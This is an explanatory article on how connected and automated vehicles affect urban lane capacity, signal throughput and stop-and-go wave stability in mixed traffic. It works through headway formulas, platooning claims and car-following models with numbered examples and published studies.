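# Mixed-autonomy traffic: estimating how connected and automated vehicles change urban travel time, emissions and collision risk as their share grows

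## What mixed traffic is, and what an estimate of its effects must specify

Mixed-autonomy traffic is traffic in which human-driven and automated cars share the same lanes and signals. In an automated vehicle, a computer controls the speed and, in more advanced forms, also steers and chooses the route. Cities will have mixed traffic for decades because people keep cars for a long time. The average passenger vehicle in the United States is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council.

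Practical questions about mixed traffic usually come from city planners, who expect, say, a fifth of cars to be automated by some year and want to know how travel time, fuel use, emissions and near-collisions will change. Nobody can answer that without knowing which cars make up the fifth, how closely they follow the car ahead, whether their drivers switch the automation on, and how the city will run its traffic signals. Each of these can change the forecast from an improvement to a loss.

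### Three kinds of automated vehicle

The most common kind by far is the ordinary car with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses the car's sensors to keep a set time gap behind the vehicle ahead. The driver picks the gap, steers and watches the road. Many newer cars also have lane centering, which steers the car, though the driver must still supervise. Engineers class ACC alone as Level 1 automation and ACC with lane centering as Level 2. The difference matters less for traffic flow than it may seem, because the speed control sets the distance between cars at both levels.

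PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a count by nine carmakers working with the US road-safety regulator, reports adaptive cruise control (ACC) on 4.7 percent of their model-year 2015 vehicles and 68.2 percent of their model-year 2023 vehicles. Over those nine model years, about 37 million of the 98 million vehicles they built, or 38 percent, had ACC. That overstates the share on American roads in 2023, because owners have scrapped some of these vehicles and the count excludes older cars and other makers.

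In China, 70 percent of new passenger cars have combined driver assistance, which controls steering and speed together, according to an industry ministry figure reported in Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Over 30 percent have a version that also follows a navigation route. For Europe, the market-data company S&P Global expects more than 26 million vehicles to have Level 2 or higher automation by the end of 2026. That is roughly 6 percent of the total of about 440 million vehicles implied by its figures.

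Robotaxis are the second kind, and there are very few of them. A robotaxi drives with nobody at the wheel, inside an area that its operator has mapped and a regulator has approved. It exchanges data with its operator but does not coordinate speeds or gaps with the cars around it. To other traffic, it is another independently driven car with its own driving patterns.

Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its reported target for the end of 2026 was 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Among Chinese companies, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*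 (2026). WeRide, a rival, had over 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to the business site Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), which doesn't say how many of them are taxis.

Yang (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, operated in 30 cities and drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, but does not give the number of cars. If each car covered 200 to 300 km a day, which is a guess, the service would have needed about 1,200 to 1,850 cars in daily use. The four companies together would then have about ten thousand vehicles, spread over dozens of cities.

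The third kind is the connected and automated vehicle (CAV), which exchanges data with other vehicles or with traffic signals. Its best-known function is cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). An ordinary ACC system takes time to detect that the car ahead is braking because it relies on successive radar or camera readings. With CACC, the car ahead transmits its speed and acceleration several times a second, and the following car's computer acts on the message directly. This shorter delay allows the cars to travel closer together. A connected car can also receive a traffic signal's timing and slow down early to arrive on green, a form of eco-driving.

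Much of the optimism about automated traffic rests on vehicles of this third kind, which are the hardest to find on a street. Engineers have driven them in trials since at least 2009, when a Dutch project began fitting CACC to seven Toyota Priuses, but none of the fleet figures above includes a count of cars using CACC in everyday traffic. A car described as "connected" may not have it. China's new standard for "intelligent and connected vehicles" regulates driver assistance functions, and an internet connection does not by itself give a car braking data from the car in front. A forecast that assumes a fifth of cars keep CACC gaps is therefore a poor guide to a city where a fifth of cars have ACC.

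### Three meanings of "share"

"Twenty percent automated" can mean that 20% of registered cars have an automated driving function, that 20% of the vehicles on a given street at a given hour have one, or that 20% of the vehicles on that street have it switched on and, if it depends on communication, are connected. Only the third share affects traffic, but most published statistics are for the first or for a less direct measure, such as the share of new models that offer the function.

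US figures for the share of ACC with lane centering in 2023 range from 5 to 54 percent, depending on what is counted. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which US insurers fund, found the function standard or optional on 54 percent of 2023 model lines. Among the cars that PARTS members built for that model year, 34 percent had a closely similar function. Among all vehicles registered in 2023, 12 percent were of a model and year that offered it, and the institute estimated that only 5 percent had it. None of these figures measures how often drivers switch it on. Forecasts also suggest slow growth. The National Safety Council cites a newer forecast of 24 percent of registered vehicles by 2029, and the 2024 study predicted that the share would not reach 95 percent until after 2050.

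The gap is reversed for robotaxis, which are a tiny part of the registered fleet but work most of the day in a few districts. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, with service areas of more than 860, 310 and 900 square kilometres respectively. Los Angeles therefore has about twice as many robotaxis per square kilometre as San Francisco and five times as many as Phoenix. Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is roughly two dozen rides per car per day across the two Californian fleets, far more trips than a private car makes.

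Ride statistics do not measure automated vehicles' share of traffic. For instance, the distance series in Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2025) multiplies passengers by miles, so a five-mile ride with three passengers counts as 15 miles, and the empty drive to a pickup counts as zero.

An invented city with 400,000 registered cars illustrates the three meanings. One downtown street carries 1,000 vehicles between five and six in the evening. Newer cars make up a somewhat larger share of that traffic than of the city's registered cars, and robotaxis a much larger share. One in five drivers with ACC has it on, and everyone with CACC uses it.

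| Vehicle type (invented figures) | Of 400,000 registered cars | Of 1,000 vehicles on the street | Working as intended on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 80,000 (20%) | 250 (25%) | 50 (5%) |
| Robotaxi | 1,000 (0.25%) | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |
| CACC | 8,000 (2%) | 30 (3%) | about 1 (0.1%) |

A CACC car can cooperate only if the car directly ahead transmits. When 3 percent of vehicles have the equipment and they arrive in random order, each of the 30 CACC cars has a 3 percent chance of following another, so on average only about one an hour can cooperate (30 × 0.03 = 0.9). The other 29 rely on their own sensors and behave like ACC cars. One could truthfully call this city 22 percent automated, but computers control the speed of only 14 percent of the vehicles on the street.

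### The basic quantities of traffic

Suppose cars 5 metres long travel down a lane at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with 15 metres between each car and the one in front. These illustrative figures are ordinary for a busy street. The time gap, from the rear of one car passing a point to the front of the next reaching it, is 1.5 seconds. Each car takes another 0.5 seconds to pass, so the headway, measured from front to front, is 2 seconds. Dividing 3,600 seconds by 2 gives a flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour. If drivers will not follow more closely than this, and no other speed gives a shorter headway, 1,800 is the lane's capacity, the largest flow it can carry. Gap and headway are easily confused, and dividing by the 1.5-second gap instead would overstate the capacity as 2,400.

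At a traffic signal, the equivalent quantity is saturation flow, the rate at which a queue discharges through a green light, measured in vehicles per hour of green. If vehicles leave the queue at the same 2-second headway, saturation flow is 1,800. If the light is green for 30 seconds in every 90, the lane passes a third of that, or 600 vehicles per hour. The real figure is slightly lower because a couple of seconds are lost while the drivers at the front react. On most city streets, the signal limits flow more than the road between signals does.

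Flow is also density times speed, and the flow-density curve shows how flow changes as a road fills. Ten cars per kilometre at 50 km/h make a flow of 500 cars per hour. The lane in the example has a car every 20 metres, or 50 per kilometre, and at 36 km/h its flow is 1,800 cars per hour, the top of the curve. Beyond that density, adding cars reduces flow. At 100 cars per kilometre and 7.2 km/h, only 720 an hour get through. Because the same flow can occur on a free-moving road and a jammed one, an estimate that reports flow without speed or density is hard to interpret.

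Near the top of the curve, small disturbances easily disrupt traffic. When one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes a little harder, and the next brakes harder still. This creates a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backward along the line while the cars move forward. A line of cars has string stability if a disturbance shrinks from car to car. ACC systems, like human drivers, can amplify disturbances instead.

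Formulas handle waves, lane changes and mixed vehicles poorly, so most studies of a whole street or city use microsimulation, a computer model that moves every vehicle separately in small time steps. If the car ahead in the earlier example of a 15-metre gap slows to 9 metres per second, the gap shrinks to 14.9 metres after a tenth of a second. Under a following rule invented for this example, the follower brakes at half the speed difference. That gives a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, which lowers its speed from 10 to 9.95 metres per second in one step, and the program moves to the next car. A real model repeats this for thousands of vehicles and adds rules for changing lanes and obeying signals.

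The simulation produces a speed record for each vehicle. Analysts add up travel times from it, feed the speeds and accelerations into a fuel or emissions model, and search it for near-collisions using surrogate safety measures such as time to collision. All three results depend on the car-following rule the modeller chose. Emissions also depend on the assumed share of electric cars, which is separate from automation and can easily have a larger effect.

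### From one driver to a whole city

An estimate starts with driving behaviour, which determines how much traffic a lane can carry. Lanes feed intersections, intersections make up a network, and conditions on the network affect how many trips people take. The analyst has to make a choice at each step and should state it. The example street, still with invented numbers, shows how much these choices matter. Human drivers keep a 2-second headway, the signal can let through 600 vehicles an hour, and 590 arrive.

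An estimate must first specify driving behaviour, meaning the time gap each type of vehicle keeps and how it speeds up and brakes. Human driving must be specified as carefully as automated driving, because every gain or loss is measured against it. If 20 percent of the traffic is automated with a time gap of 1 second, and therefore a headway of 1.5 seconds, the average headway falls to 1.9 seconds and the street passes 632 vehicles an hour. If only the automated vehicles' gap changes, to a cautious 2 seconds, the average headway rises to 2.1 seconds, the street passes 571 vehicles an hour, and the queue grows by 19 vehicles every hour.

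An estimate of lane capacity must specify what the percentage of automated cars is a share of and how those cars are arranged. Cars with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) seldom follow one another when they are scattered at random through traffic, but always do in a dedicated lane. Lorries, buses and turning cars also lengthen headways, so a study that models only identical cars going straight ahead will overestimate capacity.

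An estimate must specify how the signal at the intersection is controlled, both with automated vehicles and in the comparison case. A signal may run a fixed timetable, lengthen its green when detectors in the road find a queue, or plan its phases from data that connected cars send. For example, the cautious cars cut the street's flow to 571 vehicles an hour, but if their approach gets 33 seconds of green instead of 30, the flow rises to 629. A study that compared this with the old street and its old timing would report a gain of about 5 percent from automation, even though the cars had reduced the flow by 5 percent and the retiming had more than made up for it. The extra 3 seconds usually come from the cross street, so the total must include the delay there.

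Estimates for a whole network depend on how vehicles choose routes. If one street speeds up, drivers and navigation apps shift trips onto it until it is no longer much faster than nearby streets. An estimate with fixed routes will therefore overstate the gain on that street and miss the effects on other streets. The analyst has to state whether vehicles can change route, what information they have when they do, and whether a fleet operator chooses routes for its own cars.

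The last link in the chain is demand, which studies often hold constant. That is defensible for an estimate of next year but doubtful for 2040, because by then people may travel more as travel gets easier, and robotaxis may drive many kilometres empty. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California already carry no passenger, according to Hubbard. In the favourable case above, with a 1-second gap, the street could pass 632 vehicles an hour. If traffic grew by 5 percent, from 590 to about 620 vehicles an hour, the signal would operate at 98 percent of capacity, the same as before there were any automated cars.

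## Calculating lane capacity from following distances

A lane's capacity in vehicles per hour is 3,600 divided by the average headway in seconds. In mixed traffic, that average depends on how closely human drivers follow the car ahead, how closely automated cars follow human drivers, and how closely connected cars follow each other. Researchers have measured all three distances, but the last only in small trials.

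### Measured following distances

At a steady speed, the distance from the front of one car to the front of the next grows almost linearly with speed: spacing = δ + τ × speed. δ is the spacing the line gives at zero speed, including the length of a car, and τ is the slope of the line, in seconds. Dividing the spacing by speed gives the headway, τ + δ/speed. The δ/speed term is a few tenths of a second on a motorway but can exceed a second in a city, so treating τ as the headway will badly overstate urban capacity.

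*Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted this line to road and test-track data for 17 car models with ACC. At the shortest gap setting, τ ranged from 0.47 to 1.33 seconds. The fit for one electric car gives a capacity of 3,593 vehicles per hour at 105 km/h, 75 percent above the human average. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the same car's headway is 0.60 + 11.78/13.9, or 1.45 seconds, which lowers the capacity to about 2,490 vehicles per hour.

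The same calculation for every car with published values gives headways at 50 km/h of 1.3 to 1.9 seconds at the shortest setting (median 1.7) and 2.3 to 3.3 seconds at the longest (median 2.9). A lane full of typical ACC cars would therefore carry about 2,100 vehicles per hour if drivers chose the shortest setting, or about 1,250 if they chose the longest. Many of the cars were tested only at speeds slightly above 50 km/h.

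Drivers seem not to choose the shortest headway setting. Li and colleagues cite a trial of 20 Volkswagen Passats in public traffic in which the average headway was longer with ACC on, and a later study of four car models that also found longer headways with ACC between 60 and 100 km/h. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a study that predicted no meaningful change in motorway capacity from ACC at the settings people use.

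The best evidence for human drivers in cities comes from queues at signals. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reproduces camera measurements from three American intersections. On average, the second car in the queue left 2.31 seconds after the first, and the sixth left 1.86 seconds after the fifth. Headways shrink along the queue because the later cars are already moving when they reach the stop line.

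The same paper has a few measurements of robotaxis, including driverless taxis filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. In the seven usable cases where one left a green light behind a human driver, the headway was always close to 2 seconds. All 169 such cases in Waymo's public dataset had longer headways. The driving in that dataset dates from before 2021, so the software may have become less cautious since, although Zhang and colleagues warn that the cities and data processing also differ. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) finds that headways vary more in the Waymo and Lyft datasets than in three others. Both papers are recent but use older driving data, and seven cases are a weak basis for a forecast about a fleet whose software changes every few months.

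CACC allows much shorter following distances. *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (Lioris, Pedarsani and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of four cars that kept a time gap of 0.6 seconds at 55 mph (89 km/h), and another of six cars with a "headway" of 0.5 seconds. The second figure is probably also a gap, since control engineers often use "headway" to mean that. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports simulations that raised the setting in steps from 0.1 seconds. The shortest setting at which the following cars' speeds barely fluctuated was 0.5 seconds.

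Each headway in the table is 0.36 seconds longer than the time gap, because a 5-metre car takes that long to pass a point at 50 km/h. The first cars in a queue move more slowly and take longer to pass, so the gaps shown for humans and robotaxis are upper limits.

| Following car | Headway (seconds) | Time gap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, leaving a green light | 1.9–2.3 | up to 1.5–1.9 |
| ACC, shortest setting | 1.3–1.9 | 1.0–1.5 |
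| ACC, longest setting | 2.3–3.3 | 1.9–2.9 |
| Robotaxi behind a human, leaving a green light | about 2.0 | up to 1.6 |
| CACC behind CACC | 0.9–1.0 | 0.5–0.6 |

### The headway formula

Suppose a share p of the cars in a lane is automated and the cars arrive in random order. A fraction 1 − p of the followers are human, and they keep a headway hH. A fraction p(1 − p) are automated cars behind a human driver, with headway hAH. The remaining p² are automated cars behind another automated car, with headway hAA. The mean headway is the average of the three, weighted by how often each occurs:

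h = (1 − p)hH + p(1 − p)hAH + p²hAA

Lane capacity in vehicles per hour is 3600/h, where h is the average headway in seconds. Each headway depends on both vehicles in the pair. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) applies the same principle to a larger set of vehicles. It assigns one of six headways to each of 32 kinds of pair, based on what the follower can do and whether cooperation is available.

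The worked example uses invented but plausible values: hH = 2.0 seconds, hAH = 2.2 and hAA = 1.0. The 2.2 lies between the medians for the shortest and longest ACC settings, and the 1.0 is close to the headway that a 0.6-second gap produces at 50 km/h. In the third column the automated cars are not connected, so they keep 2.2 seconds behind every car. The last column shows the result of a common error, giving every automated car the 1.0-second headway from the first one onwards.

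| Automated share | Connected (vehicles per hour) | Not connected | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 1,793 | 1,782 | 1,895 |
| 20% | 1,807 | 1,765 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,714 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 2,586 | 1,667 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 3,600 | 1,636 | 3,600 |

Capacity dips at first because most automated cars follow human drivers, and they leave a longer gap than a human would. At a 10 percent share, an average of nine in every 100 cars are automated and follow a human driver. Each adds 0.2 seconds compared with a human follower, or 1.8 seconds in total. Only one automated car follows another, and it saves 1 second, so the 100 cars take 0.8 seconds longer to pass. At an 80 percent share, 16 cars add 3.2 seconds in total and 64 save 1 second each, a net saving of 60.8 seconds. Most of the gain comes at high shares because doubling the share quadruples the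 number of connected pairs.

Rearranging the formula gives h = hH + p(hAH − hH) − p²(hAH − hAA), so capacity returns to its starting value when p = (hAH − hH)/(hAH − hAA). In the example that is 0.2/1.2, or 17 percent. Capacity is lowest at half that share, where the loss is under half a percent, too small to detect on a real street. The loss grows if the cars are more cautious. With hAH at 2.9 seconds, the median for the longest ACC setting, capacity falls by about 5 percent at a 24 percent share and returns to its starting value only at 47 percent.

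Without connection, capacity in the example has no late gain and falls steadily to 1,636, 9 percent below the human figure. Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Capacity Adjustment Factors for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, also warn that automated cars without communication may reduce capacity. The effect depends on the gap that drivers choose: at a 20 percent share, unconnected cars raise capacity to 1,856 if they keep 1.7 seconds and cut it to 1,651 if they keep 2.9 seconds. For the next several years, this choice will probably affect capacity more than connected pairs will.

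Only some automated cars will be connected. If half the cars are automated and half of those are connected, only a quarter of all cars can cooperate, and only 1 car in 16 is a connected car following another connected car. The mean headway is then 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.0625 × 1.2, or 2.025 seconds, and lane capacity is 1,778 vehicles per hour, slightly less than the 1,800 with no automation.

The error in the last column persists in current research. *Efficient MILP-based Urban Network Traffic Control in Mixed Autonomy* (Haris and Roncoli, 2026) adjusts signal plans to changing saturation flow, but it averages one headway for connected cars with one for human-driven cars, whatever the order of the queue. In the example, connected cars' average headway falls from 1.96 seconds at a 20 percent share to 1.24 seconds at 80 percent, so no fixed value can be right at every share.

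Half-second headways make the error worse. *Capacity Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Transportation Research Board, 2020), a set of slides by engineers working on the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, criticises studies that use such headways to reach 7,200 vehicles per hour. At 70 mph, a half-second headway puts the fronts of successive cars 51 feet (16 metres) apart. At 50 km/h the distance is 6.9 metres, which leaves less than 2 metres between 5-metre cars. A half-second gap is more defensible and gives about 4,200 vehicles per hour at 50 km/h, but again only when every car is connected.

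The formula assumes that human drivers keep the same headway whatever is in front of them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites three studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, and one of the studies attributes this to drivers exploiting the automated car's defensive style. Correcting for this seems to make little difference. If humans in the example kept 1.9 seconds behind automated cars, capacity at a 50 percent share would be 2,028 instead of 2,000.

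### Grouping and dedicated lanes

When the order is not random, the formula needs one more quantity: r, the chance that the car ahead of an automated car is also automated. The mean headway becomes

h = (1 − p)hH + p(1 − r)hAH + p·r·hAA

If the cars are in random order, r = p. At a 20 percent share in the example, capacity is 1,765 when human drivers separate all the connected cars (r = 0), 1,807 in random order, 1,948 with groups of five (r = 0.8), and 2,000 with one very long group. At low shares, grouping raises capacity far more than connection alone, but someone has to arrange the groups, and cars changing lanes to form them disturb traffic.

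Limiting group length lowers capacity at high shares. If every car is connected but every fifth car starts a new group and follows 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead, capacity is 2,903 vehicles per hour instead of 3,600. In simulations reported in the Transportation Research Board slides, raising the limit from five cars to eight made little difference below an 80 percent share, probably because long groups are rare in random traffic. The average run of automated cars is 1/(1 − p), where p is their share of traffic, which gives two cars at 50 percent and five at 80 percent.

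USDOT's *Modeling Study on Connected and Fully Automated Vehicle Platoons* (2024) reports a motorway capacity gain of up to 31 percent at a 50 percent share. At that share, the example gives a gain of 11 percent with vehicles in random order and 33 percent with complete grouping. A gain near 31 percent therefore plausibly requires a good deal of grouping, though the study and the example use different inputs.

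A dedicated lane is the most complete form of grouping, since r = 1 inside it, but human drivers lose the use of that lane. On a two-lane road with a 20 percent share, the human drivers' single lane is full at 1,800 vehicles per hour. The connected lane then carries only 450, an eighth of its capacity. The road carries 2,250 vehicles per hour in total, compared with 3,614 if all vehicles share both lanes.

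| Connected share | Both lanes mixed | One lane reserved, connected cars must use it | One lane reserved, connected cars may use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,614 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 67% | 4,500 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| 80% | 5,172 | 4,500 | 5,530 |

With these headways, reserving one of two lanes wastes space until about 57 percent of cars are connected. If connected cars must stay in their lane, the advantage disappears above 74 percent because the reserved lane is full. On a three-lane road the first threshold drops to 36 percent, since human drivers give up only a third of the road. These figures assume that the road is at capacity and every car in the reserved lane is connected. A lane reserved for ACC cars that keep 2.2 seconds would carry fewer vehicles than an ordinary one. On city streets, right turns, buses and parked vans make a reserved lane even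 harder to justify.

Cut-ins break up groups, and studies often ignore them. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven ACC cars drove 500 km in convoy on public roads, and other drivers cut in even at the shortest setting. At 50 km/h, a typical gap at the longest setting is 35 metres, which leaves plenty of room for another car. A 0.6-second gap is only about 8 metres and much less inviting, but drivers who need to reach a turn lane will sometimes force their way in. If cut-ins break one connected pair in five at an 80 percent share, capacity in the example falls from 2,586 to 2,329.

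### Queues at signals, and whether platoons double throughput

The same formula estimates saturation flow if the headways come from cars leaving a queue. As before, the start-up loss is subtracted from the green time. The automated share may need to be lowered, because many older ACC systems do not work at low speed. In one set of eight cars that Li and colleagues analysed, seven could engage ACC only above 25 mph (40 km/h). Their drivers pull away from a red light themselves, so these cars count as human-driven in the formula.

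Lioris and colleagues made the best-known claim about automation at signals, that platoons (groups of connected cars moving together at short distances) could double or triple the throughput of city streets. Their argument starts from the sound observation that intersections limit throughput. At a crossroads where every approach has one lane for going straight on and one for turning left, the eight lanes could carry 15,200 vehicles per hour at 1,900 per lane, but only two movements can safely go at once, so the intersection passes 3,800. Closer following raises this limit only if cars keep it up across the stop line, because the intersection's capacity rises in proportion to saturation flow.

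They then assumed headways of 0.75 seconds at 45 mph (72 km/h), which gives 4,800 vehicles per hour of green, 2.5 times the Highway Capacity Manual's base rate of 1,900. They also compared it with the rate they observed at an intersection in Santa Clarita, California, and found it 3.8 times higher, but that comparison is unfair. The observed rate, 1,272, comes from the first five cars in a queue and includes the 3.47 seconds before the first one crossed, while the 4,800 is for cars already at full speed.

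Lioris and colleagues then simulated 16 intersections near Los Angeles, multiplying every saturation flow and all the demand by the same factor, up to three. Queues grew in proportion, while delay per car hardly changed. This supports the claim that the network can serve twice the traffic with the same signal plan if saturation flow doubles everywhere, but the simulation assumed that doubling. The simulated queues also took up no road space, so no street could fill and block the one before it. In a separate calculation, Lioris and colleagues found that when arrivals and saturation flow both triple, a street with room for 20 cars passes only 55 percent of the flow that unlimited room would allow. Automated cars may make this worse, because some stop farther apart. One ACC model that Li and colleagues measured stopped with 9.9 metres from front to front, against about 7 for human drivers, so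 a 300-metre block would hold 30 of them instead of 43 human-driven cars.

A test with real cars gave a smaller gain. In *Improving Urban Traffic Throughput with Vehicle Platooning*, Smith, Kim and colleagues (2020) drove three connected cars 6 metres apart on a closed track and estimated a throughput of 4,463 vehicles per hour. The estimate fell to 2,731 when the cars ignored each other's planned speeds, so communication added 63 percent. In simulation, the gain was about 100 percent at the first two intersections and 45 percent at one where a slow human driver was ahead. The team also drove the platoon on public roads in Arcadia, California, but published no throughput figure for those drives.

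Their measurement starts when the lead car clears the intersection, so it leaves out the start-up delay. In an idealised platoon, all the cars start the instant the light turns green, spaced 10.5 metres from front to front, and accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared to 50 km/h. The second car takes 3.7 seconds to reach the stop line. In 30 seconds of green, 34 cars cross, whereas dividing 30 by the final headway of 0.76 seconds predicts 40. Even 34 is more than double the 14 human-driven cars that would cross with a 2-second headway and 2 seconds lost at the start. But the platoon needs a time gap of 0.43 seconds at full speed, which is shorter than in any of the road tests above.

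Doubling saturation flow also requires nearly every car to be connected. In an example from Lioris and colleagues, two human drivers in a queue of 12 cut the gain from 167 percent to 67 percent. With their 0.75-second headway in the formula and the other values unchanged, saturation flow rises by 50 percent when 75 percent of cars are connected and doubles only when about 90 percent are.

Askari, Farias and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput*, simulated partial shares of equipped vehicles, which the earlier paper left out, on an arterial road with 13 signals. Mean travel time along the main route fell from 653 seconds to 629 with 25 percent CACC, 575 with 50 percent and 550 with 75 percent. With ordinary ACC it fell almost as much, to 631, 583 and 567 seconds, so communication contributed little. Most of the improvement came from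 assuming full-speed headways of 2.5 seconds for human drivers, which is long, and 1.5 seconds for ACC, which is typical of the shortest setting in Li and colleagues' data. With a human baseline of 1.9 seconds, the gain would have been much smaller.

They also found that the order of cars in the queue affects how many get through a single green light. A queue with 25 percent ACC cars, all at the front, can pass more vehicles in a minute than one with 50 percent, all at the back. A red light 300 metres downstream cut the flow of human-driven cars from 23 to 21 in the first minute, because braking spread back to the first intersection.

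For planning, the simulations behind the Highway Capacity Manual's factors are a better guide than the steady-speed formula. In the Transportation Research Board slides, saturation flow starts at 1,800 vehicles per hour of green and rises by 40 to 50 percent when every car is connected, or by about 20 percent with cautious gaps averaging 1.1 seconds. The resulting flow of roughly 2,200 to 2,700 is well below the 3,600 in the worked example, probably in large part because cars cross the stop line while still accelerating and each platoon leader keeps a 1.5-second gap. Start-up lost time hardly fell in any of the scenarios. For a motorway lane, TxDOT's *Traffic and Safety Analysis Procedures Manual* (2024) gives an increase of up to 33 percent, from 2,400 to 3,200 vehicles per hour, again with every car connected.

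## Testing whether automated cars damp or amplify traffic waves

A lane's capacity describes cars moving at a steady speed, but stop-and-go waves often disturb traffic near capacity. An automated car damps a wave if its speed varies less than that of the car ahead, and amplifies it if its speed varies more. Researchers can calculate which will happen from the car's following rule, or measure it by driving real cars in a line. Early calculations and later measurements disagreed for the adaptive cruise control (ACC) now on sale.

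### The Intelligent Driver Model

Many traffic simulations use the Intelligent Driver Model as their following rule. Lee, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics, Instabilities, Energy Models, and Sparse Flow Smoothing*, use it for human drivers. It sets a car's acceleration as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v0)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s0 + v × T + v × (v − vlead) / (2√(ab))

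Here v is the car's speed, vlead is the speed of the car ahead and s is the gap between them. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes, and the car's acceleration falls from a at rest to zero at its desired speed v0. The exponent δ controls how late that fall comes. In traffic, the last term compares the actual gap with a desired gap, s\*, which is the sum of a standstill distance s0, the distance the car covers in a time gap T and an extra distance when it is closing on the car ahead. The constant b is a comfortable braking rate.

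Lee and colleagues use a = 1.3 and b = 2 metres per second squared, v0 = 30 metres per second, δ = 4, T = 1 second and s0 = 1 metre. With these values, a car following at a steady 10 metres per second keeps a gap of 11.1 metres. If the car ahead drops to 9 metres per second, the desired gap rises to 14.1 metres and the follower brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared.

SUMO, the open-source simulator they built on, does not directly produce stop-and-go waves, so they chose the values to make traffic unstable at about the density where flow peaks, and added random noise to the accelerations to set off waves. Anyone judging a simulation should check early whether its human drivers create waves about as often as real ones do. If they create none, automated cars have nothing to smooth, and if they create too many, the simulation will exaggerate the benefit.

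### Calculating whether a line of cars damps slow waves

Near a steady speed, three sensitivities are enough to describe a following rule of this kind. The first, fs, is the extra acceleration for each extra metre of gap. The second, fd, is the extra acceleration for each metre per second by which the car ahead is faster. The third, fv, is the change in acceleration for each extra metre per second of the car's own speed, with the gap and the speed difference held fixed. It is negative because the target gap grows with speed.

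Suppose the speed of the car ahead swings gently up and down, and let ω be 2π divided by the period of the swing in seconds. The follower's speed swings with the same period. The ratio G of the follower's swing to the leader's is given by

G² = (fs² + fd²ω²) / [(fs − ω²)² + (fd − fv)²ω²]

Multiplied out, the denominator is fs² + [(fd − fv)² − 2fs]ω² + ω⁴. In a slow wave ω is small and the ω⁴ term is negligible. Expanding what remains and taking the square root gives

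G ≈ 1 − Dω², where D = (fv²/2 − fd·fv − fs)/fs²

A positive D means the follower damps slow waves. Reacting to speed raises D, since fd·fv is negative and the formula subtracts it. Reacting to the gap lowers D, because a driver who has fallen behind must go faster than the car ahead to catch up, and then has to brake.

The ratios multiply along a line of cars, which for slow waves is equivalent to adding the values of D. A mixed line therefore damps slow waves when the average D of its vehicles is positive, regardless of their order. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the same condition in different notation.

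The values in this example are invented. The time gap column shows −fv/fs, which equals τ, the slope of spacing against speed used in the capacity calculations.

| Following behaviour | fs | fd | fv | Time gap (seconds) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Damping controller | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Cruise control | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.12 | 1.2 | −3.3 |

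If a share p of the cars has the damping controller, the average D is 8p − 1.6(1 − p). This reaches zero at p = 1.6/9.6, so the controller can stabilise the line against slow waves when about 17 percent of cars have it. The cruise control has a lower D than the human drivers it replaces, so it makes slow waves worse at any share. If 40 percent of cars drive with this cruise control on, the share of cars that must have the damping controller rises from 17 to 24 percent.

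*Stability of multi-population traffic flows* (2022) points out that a controller can stabilise traffic at a much lower share if it hardly reacts to the gap. In the example, halving fs to 0.05 raises D to 52 and cuts the critical share to 3 percent, but it also doubles the time gap to 4 seconds, which would reduce capacity considerably. Halving fv as well keeps the time gap at 2 seconds and gives a critical share of 10 percent.

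For the Intelligent Driver Model with Lee and colleagues' values, D is negative at steady speeds from about 5 to 60 km/h, which covers most city driving, and positive at higher speeds. This calculation applies the closing term whether the gap is shrinking or growing. A line of cars can therefore be stable at one speed and unstable at another, so a critical share holds only for the speed at which it was calculated.

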